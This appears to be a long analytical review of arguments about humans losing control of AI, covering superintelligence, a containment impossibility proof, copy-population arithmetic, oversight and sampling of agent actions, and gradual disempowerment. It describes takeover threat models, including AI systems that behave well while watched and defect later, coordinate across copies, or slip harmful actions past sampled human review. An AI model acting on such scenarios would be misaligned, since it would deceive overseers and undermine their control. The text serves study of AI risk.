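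Stix and colleagues find a more explicit reference to superintelligence in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND. As its subtitle, *Visions for Potential AGI Futures*, indicates, the paper describes possible futures. These can illustrate how people might lose control of a superintelligence, but they can't show that people would keep control of AI systems that fall short of superintelligence.

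Some writers use superintelligence to mark the worst case. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, lists six kinds of danger from AI. One is an existential threat "due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence". Another is that people gradually stop making decisions because they have adopted AI too widely. People would lose control in the everyday sense in both cases, but the list uses "loss of control" only for the first. This is a choice of vocabulary, so it gives no reason to think that people will stay in control until superintelligence arrives.

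The best-known public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the statement and announced it in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

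A note published with the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists several concerns, including economic obsolescence, losses of freedom and control, and possible extinction. The signatories agreed that superintelligence might be uncontrollable, but they did not claim that less capable systems are safe. Russell signed it, although his argument requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The note also contrasts superintelligence with AI tools that could bring great benefits. A ban that leaves those tools alone is probably easier for people as different as a duke, a computer scientist and a political strategist to agree on.

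### Can anyone prove that a superintelligence is uncontrollable?

Some computer scientists have tried to prove mathematically that people could not contain a superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem for every program and every input.

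Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. This requires a checker that can examine any program with any input and always correctly answer whether running it will harm people. They prove that no such checker can exist:

1. Take any program T and any input, and suppose you want to know whether T will stop.
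2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that runs T on that input and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone itself.
3. HaltHarm will harm people if T stops, and will never harm anyone if T runs for ever.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If it answers "harmful", you know that T stops. If it answers "harmless", you know that T runs for ever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved to be impossible.

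This proof doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm could simply count to ten and then do the damage. Alfonseca and colleagues bring in superintelligence afterwards, by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An ordinary laptop can do that too, apart from its limited memory. They also quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". If the proof showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would show the same about a laptop, or a person following rules with enough paper.

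The proof also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single method gives the right answer for every program, but engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. They already do this for some critical software, such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would have to take the state of the world as input. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

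A checker could also be overly cautious. Suppose it spends an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and blocks the program if it can't find one. It would block many harmless programs, but as long as its proofs were sound it would never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition excludes this kind of containment because it requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless. Such a checker is still mathematically possible, though it might make a superintelligence nearly useless, and the owners might not put up with that for long.

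Alfonseca and colleagues' example of the busy beaver shows that specific cases can be solved even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that makes the most marks on its tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, researchers knew of a five-state program, found in 1989, that runs for 47,176,870 steps, but they had not ruled out about 40 other programs of that size. In 2024, an online collaboration that included many amateurs resolved all the remaining cases, using different techniques for different groups of programs, and proved that no five-state program runs for longer before stopping.

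Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees of safety and are still confident, for all practical purposes, that these programs won't start a nuclear war. They think it is "not obvious" that we could be as confident about a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory can't settle this. Their result does mean that no test can perfectly detect harmful behaviour in all programs, but this limit applies to simple programs as well as superintelligent ones.

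### If superintelligence is far away

People who think only a superintelligence could permanently escape human control can use that view to play down the danger. They can argue that if superintelligence is a long way off, so is a lasting loss of control. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence is a long way off in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that we would need the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than us.

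Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in November 2016, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had not claimed superintelligence was imminent, so experts who expected it in more than 25 years were not contradicting him. A danger more than 25 years away can still need early work. Barnett and Scher think it may take decades of research to learn how to shape an advanced system's goals reliably, and Bourgon thinks it may take generations.

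Etzioni's survey also predates the rise of large language models, and many forecasts have shortened since. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, and they expect machines to go from around human level to superhuman in less than a decade. So people who focus on superintelligence can reach the opposite conclusion from the sceptics just because they expect it to arrive sooner.

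Another problem with the sceptical argument is that it works only if superintelligence is necessary for a lasting loss of control. Good, Bostrom and MIRI's researchers argue at most that it would be sufficient. Sceptics therefore have to defend for themselves the claim that only a system able to out-think every human institution could escape for good, and evidence that superintelligence is far away doesn't support that claim. To use LeCun's example, a machine might be much worse than a cat at finding its way around a kitchen and still be better than nearly everyone at finding flaws in the software meant to contain it.

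## Could systems no smarter than people escape human control?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought people could lose control of a machine just by being too slow for it. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines often outdo people at particular tasks "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence".

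If he was right, a system no smarter than people could still escape their control as long as it had some other advantage, such as speed, numbers, good coordination or exceptional skill in a few important fields. Real systems may well combine these advantages, but their effects are easier to judge one at a time.

### Speed

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they might not understand it until the machine had finished. Similarly, a driver may see a wall too late to stop before hitting it. Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines has to keep pace with their performance.

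He also pointed out that an off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his body's position. In another example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he has made six months' worth of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. The factory's program is far less intelligent than its owner and doesn't resist him.

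The owner can still stop the factory once he knows there is a problem. If a machine's only advantage is speed, people lose effective control only until they catch up. If the damage is a warehouse full of bottles, they can recover from it. Wiener also considered machines that learn to fight a "push-button war" by playing war games, because nobody could give them enough experience of real wars. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival, and noticing the mistake afterwards would not help.

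Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think speed seldom matters this much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that most real-world tasks don't need fast reactions or long, quick calculations. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools to handle the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

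The "flash crash" of May 2010 gives both sides some support. American share prices fell several per cent within minutes, faster than regulators could work out what was happening. Prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. People were too slow to stop the fall themselves, but the safeguard they had already built could. Such a safeguard works only if somebody has foreseen the problem well enough to choose its trigger.

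### Numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that people somehow keep building systems that work together against them, and considers who would win. He doesn't try to establish that the systems would want to defeat humanity.

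Karnofsky's argument depends on AI costing much more to train than to run, just as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows but running one more copy costs very little. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. His figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such a system might need. They count basic arithmetic operations:

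1. Training the system takes 10^30 operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years.

The developer could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to buy more hardware and could also research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

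Both inputs were rough assumptions about a system built around 2036, and figures for recent models give a much smaller population. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. If each copy still needed 10^14 operations per second, that much computation could run about 160,000 copies for a year.

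Another way to check the argument is to estimate how much text a model could produce with the computing used to train it. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and running the model takes about two. The computing used to train a model of any size can therefore run it for about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same computing could produce about 47 trillion. A copy running nonstop at 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk, would produce about 315 million tokens in a year. The computing used for training could therefore run about 150,000 copies for a year.

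A population of 150,000 is comparable to the workforce of a very large company and far too small to rival humanity. But neither Grok 4 nor Llama 3.1 can do the full range of remote work that Karnofsky had in mind, and the first system that can may need far more training. The calculation also leaves out any chips that the developer didn't use for training. And if training took three months, the same chips could then run about 600,000 copies at once. On the other hand, chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training, and a system that reasons at length before it acts uses many more tokens on each task. Anyone able to train such a system could probably run a great many copies of it, though 300 million is not a good forecast.

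People could try to switch off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find some way to protect itself. This is his judgement, and the arithmetic is not evidence for or against it. Many companies and governments could also have AI of their own, so that no single system dominated. Karnofsky thinks this would not make people safer if the systems all had goals different from people's and were willing to cooperate with each other.

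### Coordination

Large numbers of AI systems matter much less if the systems can't work together. Human rebellions face this problem because nobody wants to rebel alone. Karnofsky compares AI systems to a population before a revolution, when people mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together. He expects some warning signs but notes that people can go from peace to fighting quickly.

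Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than people do. They have the same training, so they are likely to react to a situation in the same way, and they can exchange messages much faster than people can read them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts is sceptical of several standard arguments for AI catastrophe, but in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows.

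Copies of a model also share its faults, so somebody who finds a way to stop one copy has probably found a way to stop them all. And systems that different people have set to different tasks may have no reason to cooperate. Grace imagines a world in which one AI tries to make Walmart profitable, another tries to win an election for the Democratic Party, and another directs traffic. Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the systems share a goal opposed to ours.

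If a million copies did work together, it would be hard to say whether they were still "no smarter than people". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes three forms that superintelligence could take. One thinks much as a person does but far faster, one consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing organisation, and one thinks much better. So someone who accepts the superintelligence threshold could keep it by counting Karnofsky's copies, taken together, as a superintelligence. But a regulator who tested a single copy would find an ordinary, competent worker and get no warning of what the copies could do together.

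### Skill in a few fields

Wiener described draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, could beat their programmer, though they were clumsy at finishing off a game. He wrote that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, meaning that the maker could no longer foresee or match their play. The maker could still unplug the computer, because skill at draughts gave the programs no power over anything else.

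In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more specific about which skills matter. He focuses on systems that are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. A system able to plan uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is reasonably accurate about what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

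Carlsmith's category sets a threshold between Russell's "sufficiently capable machine" and Bostrom's superintelligence. A system could qualify by being the world's best political strategist, even if it was bad at physics, but one that was only as good as a competent professional at everything wouldn't, because it wouldn't beat the best humans at anything. Carlsmith uses the category to focus on systems that would be especially worrying, and doesn't claim that all others are safe. The individual copies in Karnofsky's scenario might fall outside the category, since he supposes only that they have skills like those of unusually well-paid people.

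*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, defines "prepotent" AI without reference to intelligence. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed that they should. A system that governments could stop by acting together would not be prepotent, even if they failed to agree.

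In principle, a machine no more intelligent than an insect could be prepotent if it could copy itself faster than people could destroy it. A highly intelligent system would not be prepotent if people could reliably switch it off. The definition doesn't assume a theory of what makes AI dangerous, but this makes it hard to use in advance, because whether humanity could stop a system is harder to measure than how well it writes code. Critch and Krueger discuss a scenario in which a developer deploys a prepotent system without realising it.

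A system can be far better than people only at tasks that leave room for improvement. Noughts and crosses, Grace's example, leaves none because a careful person already plays it perfectly. Other tasks leave little room because they are too hard. For example, AI may not be able to forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Grace guesses the fields that matter for power leave a lot of room, but says this isn't obvious.

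Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which a chatbot persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. An AI system could therefore be much better than people at changing opinions or raising donations without proving their prediction wrong, and those skills might still greatly help a system gain allies.

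### What people need to stay in control

These routes all depend on what people can do in response. Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, describe four things that a person or organisation needs:

1. It must be able to set goals, and change or drop them when circumstances change.
2. It must have a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again.
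3. It must have "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever might disrupt its plans.
4. The people and systems working for it must have goals that fit its own wherever their work overlaps.

Misalignment is a failure of the fourth requirement. Wiener's factory owner failed at the second, because his control loop was bad at sensing. He could have shut down the factory at any time, but he learned six months late that nobody wanted the bottles.

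The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby set out the idea of requisite variety in 1956. In a simple version, a controller faces D kinds of disturbance and has R possible responses. If no response turns two different disturbances into the same result, the controller can't reduce the number of possible results below D ÷ R. A guard with three responses to 12 kinds of trouble must accept at least four different results. To guarantee the same result every time, the guard needs 12 responses, one for each kind of trouble. The formula doesn't include the intelligence of whatever causes the trouble.

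Chin and colleagues apply the idea broadly. Variety includes strength, since a heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. It also includes time, since even a powerful heater won't keep a room comfortable if its thermostat checks the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater set never to run at full power has less variety in practice than its design allows. Similarly, a company may have an off switch for its AI agents but a policy of never using it during business hours.

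Many small disturbances can also overwhelm a controller that could deal with any one of them. Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents and each takes 100 actions a day, such as sending an email or changing a file. If one person can properly review 200 actions a day, the company needs 15,000 people to review all 3 million daily actions. It needs that many however clever the agents are, or more if their work becomes so complicated that each review takes longer.

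Checking a random 1 per cent of actions would take 150 people. If three of the day's 3 million actions were seriously harmful, the sample would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. An automatic monitor that picked out one action in every thousand would leave 3,000 for people to check, which would take 15 reviewers. The company would then depend on the monitor to include the harmful actions in those 3,000. The agents' intelligence could matter a great deal here, because harmful actions are harder to recognise in work that the monitor and the reviewers don't understand.

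The company could keep control with fewer than 15,000 reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor call having a person approve every action an extreme model of oversight. They expect that the reviewers would end up approving actions without really looking, or that competitors with less safe methods would drive the company out of business. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd, who can control a flock with a dog's help without controlling each sheep.

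An off switch also breaks the assumption behind Ashby's formula, because it turns thousands of different problems into one result, a stopped fleet of agents. With a working switch, 15 reviewers might be enough to keep the company in control of the agents, as long as somebody notices a problem in time. But if stopping the agents leaves the company unable to pay its staff or deliver its orders, then by Chin and colleagues' definition it still controls the agents but has lost control of its business.

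### Does intelligence give a system power?

Grace thinks many arguments about AI overestimate what intelligence can do by itself. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because his society has accumulated knowledge over a very long time and is good at coordinating. The Manhattan Project took around 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So she doesn't expect a machine that is somewhat smarter than the best human to develop better weapons than a whole society can.

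An AI system would also lack advantages that people get from society. Grace lists money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness. AI systems may have no legal rights, and any money they earn may go to their owners. She estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is useful but would not help anyone take over the world.

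These objections target the idea that a few superhuman machines would quickly overpower humanity, so they don't show that less intelligent systems are safe. If people owe their power mainly to numbers, shared knowledge and coordination, AI systems might gain power in the same way without being smarter than we are. Grace partly agrees. She thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would fall somewhere between these, and 150,000 copies would be much nearer the lower end. The risk depends on how much thinking the systems do in total and how much of it goes towards gaining power. Grace thinks most of it may go towards the work people gave them.

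Grace also compares AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that don't match everyone else's and can do things that no individual could, but she thinks people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. She anticipates the obvious reply that corporations are made of people. An employee can refuse an order or report a crime. A company staffed by copies of one AI model might have nobody who would do either, though the model's developer could try to train it to.

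Her other objection is that people will have AI too. In 2022, an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using an image generator. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people working with its help. If they are right, comparing AI with unaided people gives a misleading threshold and will become more misleading as the tools improve.

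A commenter on Grace's essay replied that if AI is better than a person, then two AI systems will beat a person working with one. This is true where the person adds nothing, as in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human partner can hardly do better than leave the decisions to the machine. The reply is weaker where the person has something the AI lacks, such as the legal authority to close a data centre or the key to the building. A more serious problem arises if the AI systems that people rely on for help are unreliable. Karnofsky thinks the danger would be greatest if those systems were cooperating with the ones people were trying to stop.

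Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Russell that intelligence is the wrong thing to focus on, although they are much more optimistic. They argue that growing capabilities may give AI systems more power, which may lead to a loss of control. They say it is irrelevant whether those capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they want to prevent those capabilities from giving AI systems more power. Their methods include giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible where possible, auditing it regularly and installing circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit.

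These methods work only if companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies mostly will, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they fail to recognise how great the changes from superintelligent AI may be, but this objection doesn't address what less capable systems could do. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly raises a problem that doesn't depend on superintelligence, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on the risks of doing things faster and in larger volumes. For example, when employers turned down qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, a person had to make each decision, whereas an automated system can reject many applicants without one.

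Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, because much of it is secret and they think it needs a separate analysis. They also accept that if one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Such an agent wouldn't need to be smarter than the people who installed it. They accept, too, that a company powerful enough to cause such a disaster might not be deterred by the prospect of going out of business. They see this mainly as a problem of concentrated power, and would address it by preventing any single company's system from becoming so widespread.

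## Can control be lost gradually, through reliance on AI?

People could lose control of AI systems that never resist them, by depending on them too much. Katja Grace and two colleagues describe how this could happen in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them and eventually no longer control the future. Grace and her colleagues add that the argument may also work if AI is only cheaper or faster than people.

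Their main counterargument is that people already own software far better than them at many things, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who lets a satnav choose the route still chooses where to go. So anyone who argues that control can be lost gradually has to explain how handing over a task could turn into losing control of it.

### How a bank could lose control of its lending

Imagine a bank whose loan officers decide which small businesses can borrow money. Assessing an application takes an officer a week and costs £300. A new AI system does it in a minute for £1, and its decisions are about as good.

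At first the AI only makes recommendations. The officers check a few hundred, find them sensible and start approving nearly all new ones. Some of this trust is reasonable, but some is probably automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

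Then a rival bank gets rid of its loan officers and offers decisions within minutes and lower interest rates. Customers start to leave, so the directors let the AI decide all but the largest loans, even though they don't want to give up control of lending.

Over the next ten years, the remaining officers get out of practice or retire, and the bank doesn't train new ones. There is a little evidence that skills fade this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 per cent three months after they began using it. One short study can't show what happens to a profession over decades, but a bank that has stopped training loan officers will run out of them anyway. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss of skills can begin before AI can do the job, because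 people have little reason to learn a skill they expect a machine to take over.

Finally, the directors discover that the AI has been turning down almost every new business. They had told it to minimise missed payments, and new businesses miss more of them. The supplier adjusts the system, but nobody at the bank can judge a loan well enough to tell whether the adjustment worked. The directors could switch the system off, but the bank would fail within three months if it stopped lending, and training enough loan officers would take two years.

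The bank lost control once its staff could no longer judge the AI's decisions and replacing the AI would take longer than the bank could survive without it. Nothing visible happened at that point. The AI had been making nearly all the decisions for years, but the directors could have taken them back while experienced officers still worked there. They might have noticed the danger if they had rehearsed working without the AI. Some researchers suggest "reliance drills" to check whether employees depend too much on AI. A bank that tried to lend without its AI for one week a year would find out when it no longer could.

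### Why governments and the public might not step in

One bank's loss of control needn't be a disaster for anyone else. A regulator could order every bank to keep enough trained officers to take over, and no bank would lose customers to competitors by obeying. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also weaken the governments and the public that would have to impose such rules.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that large institutions serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for workers has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies therefore depend on people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income unless governments redistributed a great deal of money, and companies would have less reason to produce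 what people want.

States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders, and sometimes they refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on revenue from a source such as oil and can give its citizens less attention. If AI also ran the police and the army, the government would no longer have to worry that police or soldiers might refuse orders.

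The paper makes a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without people. This is the most speculative part of the paper, since AI systems would have to take part in culture largely on their own.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another could still leave people with less influence. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. This would solve their economic problem, but they would have to trust the government more when it had less reason to listen to them.

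People could gradually lose influence over what happens while staying rich, perhaps richer than ever, so the outcome might not look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies can outbid them for land and energy.

Whether reliance on AI gradually erodes human control depends heavily on how much it costs to keep people in charge. Suppose a company with no human oversight grows by 10 per cent a year, and a rival with careful oversight grows by 9.5 per cent. After about 48 years, the first company is 100 times its original size, while the careful one is about 80 times its original size and still matters a great deal. If oversight cuts growth to 5 per cent, the careful company is only about 11 times its original size. Competition is harsher where customers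 can easily switch, as they can between two almost identical loans. Still, cheap oversight could survive in many industries, and making it cheaper would be one way to resist the loss of control.

### Would people notice?

The bank's directors wanted sound lending, but they had given their AI a target that was easy to measure, missed payments. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the same thing could happen throughout society. AI learns by trial and error, which works best when somebody can quickly measure the results. So it will be better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at persuading you than at helping you work out what is true.

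People will correct these targets for a while. If the police reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, a government can start measuring something else. Christiano expects society eventually to become too complicated for people to do this unaided. He expects them to use AI to choose the new targets, and that AI will have easily measured targets of its own. He calls this ending "going out with a whimper". He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time.

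Andrew Critch, who helped develop the idea of prepotent AI, describes a more physical version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff so well that it replaces most managers, and companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies run by people. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

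Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies' transactions. The ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

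The production web scenario, in which people run out of oxygen, is hard to reconcile with AI that does what its owners want, because the owners would run out too. A system that understood their wishes and was honest with them would surely warn them. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does its own job as instructed. That is plausible for something like the decline of small towns, where no single decision does much harm, but much less plausible for running out of oxygen. People would miss such an obvious danger, or fail to act on it, only if their AI misled them or their governments were unable to cooperate.

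### How capable would the AI have to be?

A bank could lose control of its lending to an AI system that is no better than its staff at assessing loans and worse than them at everything else. Most accounts of whole societies losing control depend on much more capable systems.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will be more competitive than people in almost every role in society, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. This doesn't require superintelligence, because a machine can take someone's job by being slightly better, or by being equally good and much cheaper. But it does require far more than a bank using AI to assess loans. Even a society where AI does half of all work might still need people enough to keep its institutions responsive to them.

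Critch also assumes that AI can do nearly all management and engineering, and that robots can build and run factories. Christiano's first scenario is less specific, but it requires AI's methods to outperform human reasoning at steering large institutions. His second scenario is a more sudden failure in which some AI systems try to gain influence, behave well while they are being watched, and stop cooperating once people can no longer recover. He thinks such systems could be suppressed only while people could out-think them. This second scenario is active loss of control, though years of growing reliance on AI would have made it possible.

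The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a less demanding account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

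Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals are using household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this requires superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at most things. But she is describing how a society might collapse, which isn't quite the same as losing control of AI, because some of the harm comes from criminals and governments using AI as they intend.

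In another of Critch's stories, the AI can be even less capable. Two hostile countries use AI to detect each other's attacks, and each has publicly ordered its staff to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the staff start a war that kills everyone. People make the final decision, but they have gradually come to rely on a machine for the facts, and they lose control within minutes when it fails.

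### Could people still change course?

It may seem odd to say that people have lost control if nobody is stopping them from taking decisions back. A man who stays in a job for the salary is still free to leave. The bank is in a worse position, since taking decisions back would destroy it, but a country has more options. It could nationalise the bank or pay for two years of training.

Most writers who worry about gradual loss of control think that anyone who cut back on AI alone would lose too much. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's production web scenario, people ask their governments to shut the web down, but Critch imagines that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. AI is not prepotent if people could stop it by all agreeing to, so people who only fail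 to agree still have control in an important sense. The production web eventually becomes prepotent because the companies defend their factories too well for people to stop them even by acting together.

Gradual reliance can leave people unable to take back control by force. Christiano imagines generals who issue an order to an automated army and find that nothing happens. A commenter on his essay warned that readers tend to overlook this and conclude that his scenarios involve no robot armies.

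In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving out organised opposition. He thinks they treat technology as a force that people merely react to. In their scenarios, he argues, each change makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts this. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

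Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could lead to strikes, new laws or violent conflict long before AI could run an economy.

The criticism fits Kasirzadeh quite well. When citizens in her account resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it. The criticism is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and organise. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they propose countermeasures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain so much by evading them. Jedlička gives good reasons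 to think that disempowerment wouldn't proceed smoothly. He doesn't show that the opposition would win, and a badly timed conflict could push governments to automate their armies sooner.

### Does this count as loss of control?

One objection is that people can't lose control they never had, and Chin and colleagues mention a version of it. Nobody controls the world economy now, and many citizens would say the same of their government's bureaucracy. Christiano concedes that the early stages of his scenario would look much like corporate lobbying, or like managers who serve themselves at their shareholders' expense.

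But people can influence an institution that no individual controls. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and soldiers can refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's worst regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove that dependence for the first time. This reply is strong if AI replaces nearly everyone, but weak if it only makes existing bureaucracies somewhat harder to deal with.

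Some experts would accept the danger but not call it loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out conditions for loss of control that describe only the active kind, and discusses reliance on AI separately, in a section on human autonomy. That section mentions concerns that people with weaker skills may be worse at overseeing AI and that such effects could build up across society, but calls these possibilities "highly speculative".

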